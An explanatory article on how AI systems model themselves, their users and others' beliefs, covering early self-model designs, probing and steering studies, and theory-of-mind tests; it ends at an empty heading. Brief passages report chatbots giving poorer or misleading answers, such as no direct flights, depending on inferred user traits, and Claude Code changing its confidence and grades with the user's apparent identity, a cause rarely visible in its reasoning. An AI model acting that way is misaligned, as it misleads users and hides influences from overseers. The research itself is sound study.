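# How AI systems represent other agents, their own past behaviour and their own abilities

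## What it means for a system to model itself or another agent

AI systems that work with people or other software hold information about them, and also about themselves. A customer-service program may record a caller's past complaints, and a robot may store a description of its own arm. Researchers in AI, robotics and philosophy study where such information is stored, whether the system uses it and how accurate it is. The subject has become more practical with language models, which are programs that learn to continue a text from huge amounts of other text. People now give these programs jobs that last for hours and then rely on their reports about the work.

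Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, to move an online shop to a new payment library. The agent has to judge whether the user knows that the new library counts money in cents, while the old one used dollars, and warn them if not. Three hours later, it has to recall that it rewrote the refund code and then undid half of the change. It also has to say whether it can finish the job, which may depend on a password it does not have.

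A partner model is information that a system holds about another agent it deals with, whether a person or a machine, and uses in deciding or answering. A language model's partner model of the person talking to it is called a user model. A self-model is information that a system holds about itself and uses in the same way. A log file that no program ever opens contains information about the system, but it is not a self-model because the system doesn't use it. These models don't have to be accurate, so a coding agent that treats an expert as a beginner still has a partner model. They don't require consciousness either, so a laptop that dims its screen when the battery runs low has a very small self-model.

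Some of these models are explicit, meaning that an engineer can point to where the information is stored, such as a database entry, a log, or a written profile with the line "prefers short answers". Others are latent, meaning that they consist of patterns in a neural network's activations, the unlabelled numbers that the network computes internally while it processes text.

### Early designs for explicit self-models

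In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, John McCarthy (1995) treated a program's consciousness of self as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. The robots he had in mind would store their knowledge as sentences in a logical language, so he could ask which sentences about itself a robot would need. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a book review he published the same year, lists many. The robot should keep a journal of its past beliefs, observations and actions. It should be able to observe its own goals and intentions and how it arrived at its beliefs, and it should know which goals it can currently achieve. The coding agent needs the journal for its refund code and the knowledge of achievable goals for its missing password.

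One item on the list, observing whether the robot knows a certain person's telephone number, is harder than it looks. The robot can establish that it knows the number by finding or deriving it, but to establish that it doesn't, it must show that the number doesn't follow from its beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs imply every sentence, so showing that even one sentence doesn't follow would prove the beliefs consistent, and Gödel proved that a theory of this sort cannot establish its own consistency. McCarthy settled for showing that the number doesn't follow if the beliefs are consistent. That is enough for the robot to stop searching its memory and ask someone.

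McCarthy (1997), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, distinguished between a program following its goals and observing them, a distinction that applies equally to present systems. A program may keep its subgoals in a stack and take the next one whenever it finishes something. McCarthy did not count this as observing its goals unless the stack was "observable and not merely obeyable". For example, a program can work through a list of ten steps without being able to answer how many are left.

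In April 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a workshop in Washington on self-aware computer systems. *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, by Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, defines explicit self-awareness as having a "full-fledged self-model" that covers the system's autobiography, situation, abilities, goals and knowledge, in a form that its general reasoning can use and communicate. The report distinguishes this from self-monitoring, which an operating system already does, and from self-explanation, the ability to recount and justify one's actions. In an example taken from McCarthy, a self-aware swimming robot could review its earlier swimming while it is not swimming, so as to swim better next time, which a fish cannot do.

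The workshop report also describes KRAKEN, a program made by the company Cycorp that collected knowledge by asking its users questions. Early versions lacked both kinds of model. They had no representation of why they were asking a question and very little of the person they were asking, so they could not choose the best way to ask it or recognise that their questions were annoying. To address this, Cycorp added a formal record of the whole interaction (what the user said, how KRAKEN interpreted it, what KRAKEN had shown the user) that the program could reason about.

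A few months earlier, Kenneth Forbus and Thomas Hinrichs at Northwestern University had set out plans for "Companions", software that would work alongside a person for weeks or months at a time. Their paper, *Self-Modeling in Companion Cognitive Systems*, proposed that each Companion would keep logs of its interactions with users, from which it could learn user models, and logs of its internal operations, from which it could learn self-models. The logs would also let a fresh copy of a component pick up roughly where a crashed one had stopped. Four years later, *Companion Cognitive Systems* (Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs, 2008) reported libraries of past problem-solving, much of it from computer games, but still listed user models and self-models among the benefits that a longer working life should bring. Recording facts about a system had proved easier than getting the system to act sensibly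 on them. A Companion's components could already check how much memory they had left and clear some of it, but the researchers had no good theory of when they should.

Roboticists modelled the body instead. Subagdja and Tan, in *Towards a Brain Inspired Model of Self-Awareness for Sociable Agents*, describe how Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) used a robot's learned model of its own body to keep it moving despite damage. Subagdja, Tay and Tan (2020) continued the explicit approach in *Who Am I?*, which presents a conversational program for people with dementia. The program stores itself in the same data structure as everyone else it meets, with an identity, mental states, memories and social ties. Its own entry differs only in having the identity tag "Oneself".

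### What happens inside a language model

In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) expected that programs could have far greater self-awareness than people, because a programmer can make every component of a machine's state readable to the program. Language models complicate this expectation. Engineers can read every number in the network, but doing so does not by itself show what the numbers mean.

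A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes new lists, called activations, from the previous ones. The network uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

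During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make it better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, and the network learns a great deal about how people write and what they tend to know. During post-training, developers train it further on example conversations, people's ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results, until it answers questions and follows instructions. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, so new facts, such as what the user said this morning or which files the agent has edited since, have to reach the network through the context window, the text it can take in at one time.

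An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The word "agent" alone also covers people. The language model writes a command, called a tool call. A surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the language model continues from there. Many language models first write a reasoning trace, which consists of working notes that come before the answer or the next action. The transcript is the full record of a run, with every message, tool call and result. It does for the coding agent roughly what McCarthy's journal was meant to do for his robot, as long as the relevant part still fits in the context window.

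The transcript is explicit, but whatever the network computes from it is latent, and researchers study that mainly with probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read some piece of information from activations. They run many texts through the network, record the activations *z* and the correct answer for each text, and fit a formula such as *w·z + b*, a weighted sum that should be high when the answer is yes and low when it is no. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim, because the probe receives the internal state and never the prompt. In steering, researchers change the activations during a run, for instance by adding a multiple of *w*, and see whether the system behaves differently.

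### Three tests for a model

A system has a model of itself or another agent, in the sense that matters for its behaviour, when it holds information about that agent that meets three conditions: someone can read the information out, changing it changes the system's behaviour in a way that fits its content, and it carries over to situations unlike those in which researchers first found it. These conditions are easy to test for a written user profile. A researcher can open the file, change "beginner" to "expert", and see whether the explanations get shorter, on new topics as well as old ones. For activations, testing each condition takes an experiment.

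Readout alone proves little, and a paper map shows why. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory where someone printed it. A chemist could read the ink off the paper. But the owner of the map uses it to find the way and does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Information in the technical sense is cheap. One variable *X* carries information about another, *Y*, whenever learning *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X* at all:

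*I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) > 0*

where *H(X)* is the uncertainty about *X* and *H(X|Y)* is what remains of it once *Y* is known. Since almost everything correlates with something else, Yetman adds further conditions: the system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour that concerns the thing represented, and the internal state must play a causal part in that behaviour.

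Probing the coding agent could mislead in the same way. Experts and beginners choose different words, so the network's activations will differ between them. A probe could distinguish the two groups almost perfectly even if the agent gives every user the same explanation.

In the experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a grammatical property about equally well whether or not the network needed that property for its task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore proposed removing the information from the activations and observing how the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Internal features chosen for both their alignment with the probe's direction and how active they were changed the language model's behaviour nearly three times as often as features chosen for alignment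 alone.

Testing for carry-over can reveal a different mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein tested earlier probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true, with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. None of the sentences contained negations. When the researchers added some that did ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. In the original data, many properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online, and the probes were evidently detecting something like this instead.

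The system's own behaviour must also extend to new cases, or it might only be retrieving stored answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman cites a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers withheld a quarter of the possible games from its training, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary play, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised sequences.

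In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same tests to one candidate for a self-model. They studied a network that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, and asked whether it represents its progress through a task. A probe predicted the remaining time with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. But when they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction and left the images alone, the prediction hardly changed, so the probe had apparently relied on the images rather than the instruction. A second probe, trained on such swaps, did respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33.

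For the intervention, they used the first kind of probe. Adding (*Δ*/‖*w*‖²)*w* to the activations changes the probe's reading, *w·z + b*, by exactly *Δ*, which let them make the network's first layer look as if the task were a fifth further along. Probes at the later layers registered no change, and the arm did not move on to later actions, so the experiment gives no evidence that the robot's controller used the progress signal. The signal still worked well as an alarm for engineers. In one test with disturbed camera images, it ranked a disturbed run above a normal one about 96% of the time.

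A negative result like this one is weaker evidence than a positive one. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength, and they call the test narrow. The probe can also be at fault. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces some failed interventions to how researchers fit their probes. Ordinary least squares amplifies noise along directions in which the activations barely vary, so the fitted direction can predict well even if the network does not use it. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reduces the problem.

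Some latent self-models do pass. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in a conversation as the language model's own message, as the user's or as a system instruction. In 13 of 25 language models, the activations set the "own" message apart. The researchers then took six language models, one of them in two modes, and overwrote the activations along a few directions per layer with the values from the user's version. All of them largely stopped claiming the message as their own, while their arithmetic stayed intact. The edits also shifted which role the language model took in a guessing game, in the five set-ups that could play it reliably. Nobody in the game asks who wrote what, but the right move depends on it. These language models track the role that the conversation's formatting assigns to a text, whether or not they generated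 the text.

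## What a language model represents about its user

Suppose a man asks a chatbot what to wear to a friend's birthday party, and it suggests dresses. When he asks what gender it takes him for, it says it has no way of knowing. Who the user is, who the chatbot takes him to be and what it says when he asks are all different. The user model is the information about him that the chatbot used to choose the dresses, and the chatbot may be unable to report it.

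Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, measure who the system takes the user to be by what it does next, and call the result a revealed belief. The researchers, from the research organisation Transluce, take a conversation *x* and add a question *zᵢ* whose answer depends on the attribute of interest, such as where to renew a driving licence. The language model *M* then responds:

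*yᵢ = M([x; zᵢ])*

Another language model judges what nationality each response assumes the user has, and the researchers combine these judgements over several responses. If the responses send the user to an office in Tokyo, the revealed belief is that the user is Japanese. An attribute can also be something the user knows, although tracking what people or characters believe is a separate research topic.

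Pretraining gives language models practice at guessing facts about an author, because such facts help to predict what the author will write next. In *Language Models Model Us*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat system, about 300 words from each of several hundred old dating profiles. It guessed the author's gender correctly 86% of the time, education 79% and ethnicity 82%, compared with 50, 56 and 60% for a baseline that used only how common each answer was. On age and sexual orientation, GPT-3.5's probability estimates were worse than the baseline's. The researchers asked directly about the author, so the results show that ordinary writing contains such information, but not that a chatbot uses it when someone asks for advice.

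### Linear probes and a dashboard

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open language model from Meta. They needed many conversations with users whose attributes they knew. No such collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations, labelled by the imaginary user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this.

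The researchers then added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's turn, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations at its last token. These "reading probes" identified the right category in 94 to 98% of new conversations, depending on the attribute. The researchers also trained "control probes" on activations at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. These were slightly less accurate but better for steering.

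To test steering, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations towards opposite values (female and male, or high and low status), and asked GPT-4 which answer belonged to which value. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93 to 100% of the questions with the control probes and 80 to 93% with the reading probes. Guessing would be right about half the time.

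Chen and colleagues built these probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner, which displayed the four estimates next to the chat. Users could change an estimate, for instance by fixing gender at "male", and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education matched what participants reported about themselves 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

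The accuracies of 94 to 98% are much weaker evidence than they seem. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe's accuracy with a floor, which is the accuracy that can be reached from a simple description of the input without a language model. To find the floor for the conversations that Chen and colleagues released, Garg trained an ordinary classifier on counts of words, pairs of words and short sequences of letters, giving more weight to the distinctive ones.

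| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts, whole conversation | Word counts, user's turns only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The counts do as well as the probes, even when they come from the user's turns alone. This is not surprising, because the role-playing programs had instructions to make the attribute show and wrote it into the text. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90% for the three attributes that allowed the comparison, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style of playing a role rather than the attribute.

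A probe on such data cannot distinguish a network that has worked out the user's age from one that merely passes the user's words along. Accuracy rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that their probes were not just picking up the raw text. But the rise doesn't settle the matter, because the raw text is enough for the same final accuracy. Garg rightly concludes only that the accuracies can neither establish a user model nor rule one out. Some other probing results do exceed what the text alone predicts. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the location of places around the world stayed well above what Garg could predict from the spelling of the names.

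Garg did not examine the steering experiments, which are better evidence because a word count cannot change a chatbot's answers. However, pushing the activations towards "low status" may make the system write about cheap hotels even if an ordinary conversation never moves them in that direction. The dashboard study offers some anecdotal evidence that ordinary conversations do have this effect. One male participant kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, and the researchers saw several similar cases in which the probe was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour.

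### Training on the system's own guesses

The labels in these conversations record what a role-player was told to be, which may differ from what Llama-2-Chat inferred about the user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels generated by the language model itself. Distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs, and here both are copies of the same language model.

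1. The researchers choose 13 attributes, from gender and income to emotional state and trust in AI. For each conversation *c* and attribute *a*, they ask the language model multiple-choice questions about the user, vary the wording and the order of the options, and average the results. This gives a probability for each possible value, written *b*ₐ(*c*).

2. One copy of the language model, the teacher, reads the conversation. Its weights are frozen, meaning that training never changes them. The researchers take its activations *h*ᴛ at one layer, at the last token, and multiply them by a matrix *A* to get a much shorter list of 128 numbers, the user vector:

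   *v = A h*ᴛ

3. A second frozen copy, the student, receives a question about the user but never sees the conversation. Another matrix, *B*, turns the user vector back into a full-length list, which the researchers add to the student's activations *h*ₛ at the same layer:

   *h*ₛ′ = *h*ₛ + *B v*

4. The student answers, giving its own probabilities *b̂*ₐ(*c*). Training adjusts *A* and *B*, and nothing else, to make these as close as possible to the probabilities from step 1. The quantity that it minimises is the average, over conversations and attributes, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

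   *L* = E[*D*ᴋʟ(*b*ₐ(*c*) ‖ *b̂*ₐ(*c*))], where *D*ᴋʟ(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the student gives less probability to answers that the language model rates as likely after reading the conversation. If the language model gives 80% to "this user trusts AI" and 20% to "this user is sceptical", while the student gives 50% to each, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The 128 numbers are the student's only information about this particular user, so it can lower the divergence only if they carry the information it needs.

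Holmov and colleagues trained the two matrices on about 50,000 conversations drawn from real chats and a collection of adversarial prompts. Probes on the 128 numbers recovered the language model's guesses nearly as well as probes on the full activations, which contain 32 times as many numbers.

To steer the model, they computed the average user vector for each value of an attribute, took the difference between two averages (such as those for male and female users), and added it through *B*. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the multiple-choice answers about the attribute. Steering the raw activations in the usual way flipped 21%, and a random change of the same size flipped 13%. The advantage over raw steering was smaller in two other language models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

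Editing one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B also changed the answers about the other twelve, in 37% of cases on average. Some of these changes might be reasonable, since people's income and education, for example, are correlated. But an engineer who edits one trait should expect others to change too.

The researchers measured the flips behind the 78% figure with multiple-choice questions, the format they had also used to train *A* and *B*. So the figure mainly reflects what the system says about the user when asked, and we should expect an advantage over a method without this training. The paper also gives examples of edits changing behaviour in open conversation, such as a story whose protagonist changes gender. The one behavioural effect it measures is on refusals. Editing the user's apparent intent changed how often Llama-3.1-8B refused a fixed set of harmful requests, while editing the user's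 gender had little more effect than a random push.

In the same paper, Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial data did much worse on natural conversations. They put an explicit cue about the user in front of ordinary requests and trained probes on the resulting activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but 0.43 on natural conversations. (The score is macro-F1, which counts rare categories as heavily as common ones and has a maximum of 1.) Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit cues. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the label of an artificial example is the cue, while the label of a natural conversation is the language model's own guess. Still, a developer who relied on the 0.99 score would greatly overestimate how well the probe performs with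 real users.

Natural conversations often contain few clues about the user, and the system then falls back on a default. Holmov and colleagues decoded the average user vector in three language models and found a male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning user in all of them. Confidence was high only for "well-meaning". Choi and colleagues found a different default when they asked Llama-3.1 systems to write a story about the user: the main character was almost always female. Since Llama-3.1's default user is male in a multiple-choice question but female in a story, a single stored entry for gender doesn't seem to explain both results.

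Holmov and colleagues accept that the beliefs may depend on how one elicits them, and Choi and colleagues note that a "true" internal representation of an attribute may not be well defined.

### Decoders and neurons

A user vector covers only the attributes that researchers thought of in advance. Choi and colleagues instead trained a decoder. It is a copy of the language model that receives activations from another run and a question in plain English, such as what the system thinks the user's nationality is. For training, they wrote pairs of texts covering 80 attributes. For example, a hidden instruction might mention that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user's message might ask how many calories to eat per day. They kept a pair only if the model's response reflected the attribute, which left about 79,000 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B.

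The decoder received activations from the user's message alone. No one could tell how often a person exercises from the wording of their question about calories, so the network must have carried that information over from the instruction. This partly answers Garg's objection, although the attribute still appeared in the full prompt.

The harder test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders. This would be expected if the decoder reads the model's beliefs about the user.

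For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time. This is no evidence that it can read gender, since guessing randomly between male and female would be right about half the time. Asking the model was right 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with a multiple-choice one. These scores are too low to come from random guessing, so the model presumably declined to guess or chose neither. Choi and colleagues suspect that asking becomes less reliable as language models become more capable.

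*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a similar gap in the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. When the user's apparent age changed abruptly during a conversation, the age a probe could read from the model's activations changed to match within one or two turns, but the model was poor at acknowledging the change or acting on it.

Choi and colleagues also used their decoders for steering. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder's prediction about the user changed, then checked whether the language model's behaviour changed too. When the decoder read a single middle layer, its prediction changed but the model's behaviour changed much less. Using a decoder that read every layer changed both for most of the attributes they tried. The two decoders had predicted user attributes about equally accurately, so a decoder's accuracy was again a poor predictor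 of how well it could steer the model.

Another check changed individual neurons, the units inside the network that each compute one number. Choi and colleagues looked for neurons that strongly influenced which country the language model assigned to a user, and chose 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one test message, a user says they can't start the day without kimchi stew and asks for an invented Wikipedia summary of themselves. Turning up the France neurons while the language model processed such messages made it more likely to write "France" as the country. The decoder's answers tracked such changes in the language model's output fairly closely, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits.

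Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, explain how to find neurons like these. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. To find one, they multiply each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly the output responds to it. A neuron that is active but doesn't affect the output gets a low score, though a probe might still pick it up. In a grammar task, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly.

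Arora and colleagues include user modelling among their case studies. They label each example with an attribute and look for neurons whose scores separate the examples that have it from those that don't. The scores are only estimates, so they then steer the candidate neurons by multiplying their activations. In another case study, Llama-3.1-8B had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and suppressing a few "Texas" neurons made it name the capitals of other states. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

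Other tools don't need labelled attributes. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains a decoder on ordinary web text. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers turn the activations of Claude models into written descriptions, some of which mention the user's gender.

### What a wrong user model does to a conversation

In the earlier example, an agent moves an online shop to a new payment library. If it wrongly takes the shop's owner for an expert, it may leave out the warning that the library counts in cents. The shop could then charge 20 cents for a 20-dollar shirt, even though everything the agent told the owner was true.

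A wrong user model can also change what the system presents as fact. When Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about transport to Hawaii, it first suggested direct and connecting flights. After they steered the user model towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A participant who had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives set his status to "low" and received a plan for eight days. Others got shorter answers after changing the education or status setting, and three found that the chatbot gave more detail when they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings that produced a better answer didn't match her own profile.

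These participants used a language model from 2023, but recent systems also respond to who the user seems to be. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which places the email address of the user's account in the context window. They gave it the same tasks under 280 user identities, supplied through the email address and a memory file. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just predicted, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10.

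Those averages are small, but some individuals had a larger effect. When the supposed user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its predictions fell by 5 points. In a comparison of 24 language models from several companies, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin. None of these people was actually using the models, so a colleague who borrowed one of their laptops would presumably get the same altered answers.

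Reading the system's reasoning would rarely reveal the cause. In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues found an explicit mention of the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials. The user would find it even harder to identify the cause, because an answer that there are no direct flights looks like information about airlines. Participants in the dashboard study noticed the differences because they could change one setting and ask the same question again.

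## How language models track what others believe

To know that the online shop's owner needs a warning, the coding agent must distinguish what the owner believes (the new library counts in dollars) from what is true (it counts in cents). This requires what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do.

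Since the 1980s, psychologists have used false-belief stories to test children's ability to track what others believe. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children are asked where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's real location instead of the place where Sally thinks it is.

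A story from BigToM, a collection of such tests for language models, works the same way. Noor, a barista, fills a milk pitcher with oat milk because a customer asked for it. While she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk without her seeing. The pitcher now contains almond milk, and the reader, who knows about the swap, believes this. Noor still believes it contains oat milk, so she will probably use it for the customer's cappuccino.

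The reader's belief is correct only because the reader took in the whole story. Someone who skipped the sentence about the coworker would believe what Noor believes. Like a reader, a language model can misread the story, but even if it gets the facts right, it has to answer a question about Noor based on her belief, not its own.

If Noor does see the swap, all three agree on almond milk. Tests need this second version as a control, because a system that always gave the outdated answer would pass the first. Together, the two versions give four combinations:

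| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True according to Noor | True according to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |

### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several language models 40 false-belief tasks. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, comparable to children of three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, comparable to six-year-olds. Nobody had trained the models to do this, so Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

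Within weeks, the psychologist Tomer Ullman responded with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which made small changes to two of the stories. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5, the best system in Kosinski's study, correctly gave a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate. But it still gave 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a friend she trusted had told her the bag held popcorn. When Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself, it gave 87%.

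In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket. When asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, it also gave the basket a 99% probability. It seems to have learned from many similar stories that people look for an object in the place it was moved from.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. In his analogy, a machine that gets a hundred small products right but fails completely on 213 × 261 evidently hasn't learned to multiply.

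Kosinski had argued that we must either accept that language models have theory of mind or admit that the tests psychologists use on people are faulty. Ullman rejected both options. The tests can be good evidence about children but poor evidence about a language model, because we have reason to think that children and models arrive at their answers differently.

The published version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a stricter test, in which a system got credit for a task only if it solved all eight of its scenarios. These were a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, again the level of six-year-olds, while two GPT-3.5 systems solved 20%. In a passage quoted by *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language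 Models* (2025), Kosinski also objected that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios that the older system failed.

Both men had a point. Ullman's changes showed that GPT-3.5 didn't have a general ability, and the drop to 20% under stricter scoring supports him. However, he hadn't tested GPT-4. GPT-4 can't have scored 75% by always giving the outdated answer, because that would fail every true-belief control, but we can't tell from the score how it got its answers.

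Some of the failures may have a cause other than poor belief tracking. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-container stories step by step to find where language models go wrong. Often the models didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A system that misses this will expect Sam to trust the label, even if it otherwise tracks beliefs well. This doesn't explain the failures on the question about Mark, who had moved the cat himself.

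### Results since the dispute

By 2026, short, clearly worded stories were no longer difficult for capable systems. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The system has to complete a sentence saying what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three open language models with about 7 billion weights did this reliably, while three with 3 billion didn't. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 made no mistakes in 60 stories.

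Systems of that generation can still fail on longer stories. Sclar and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects, and searched for the combinations that caused the most errors. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Sclar and colleagues selected the stories for their difficulty, so the figures don't measure how often a user would run into such errors. Both systems date from 2024, and the figures may not hold for the much stronger ones now in use. Adults sometimes fail altered versions of these tests too.

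Most researchers remain sceptical that language models have theory of mind, according to Cuzzolin's 2026 review, *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*. More test scores are unlikely to settle the question, since a sceptic can always suspect that the model used another shortcut. Several groups have therefore looked inside the networks.

### Noor's belief and the reader's, in one network

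Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of both beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. They gave it stories like Noor's, each followed by one of the two statements, and recorded the activations of its attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For every head they trained two probes, one to predict whether the statement is true according to the main character and one to predict whether it is true according to an all-knowing reader.

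Probes could decode the reader's view from many attention heads. For the character's view, most probes did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. This is better evidence than the probes for a user's age or gender provide, because simple word counts did equally well on those. As the table shows, what is true according to Noor depends on the combination of the word "oat" and whether she saw the swap, which a word count would miss.

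The researchers then tested whether the heads affect behaviour. Mistral had to choose between two answers about what the character believes. It was right for 95% of the stories in which the character saw the change, but for only 33% of those in which she didn't (the false-belief stories), because it usually gave the true state instead of her belief. Pushing the best heads towards "true for the character, false for the reader" raised accuracy on the false-belief stories to 66%, but lowered it to 85% on the others. Pushing them in random directions had almost no effect. When the question was what the character would do next, the original push raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 30% to 40%.

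Part of this gain may come from a general push towards answering that the character is mistaken. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy rose from 47 to 74% on false-belief stories but fell from 73 to 63% on the other stories. The share of stories it got right in both versions hardly changed, from 37 to 38%, whereas in Mistral that share rose from 31 to 58%.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, point out that a language model's representation of the all-knowing view stays stable under irrelevant changes to the prompt, while its representation of someone else's belief is sensitive to them. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, found that representations of others' beliefs improve with model size and with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), but that even rewording the prompt without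 changing its meaning can damage them. Their earlier workshop paper, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), found this sensitivity even with changes that ought to help.

Ullman found a similar effect in GPT-3.5. He first reported that it failed a second question about the transparent bag, which asked what Sam loves eating. He later traced the failure to a double space he had typed by accident. With a single space, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer.

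### The lookback mechanism

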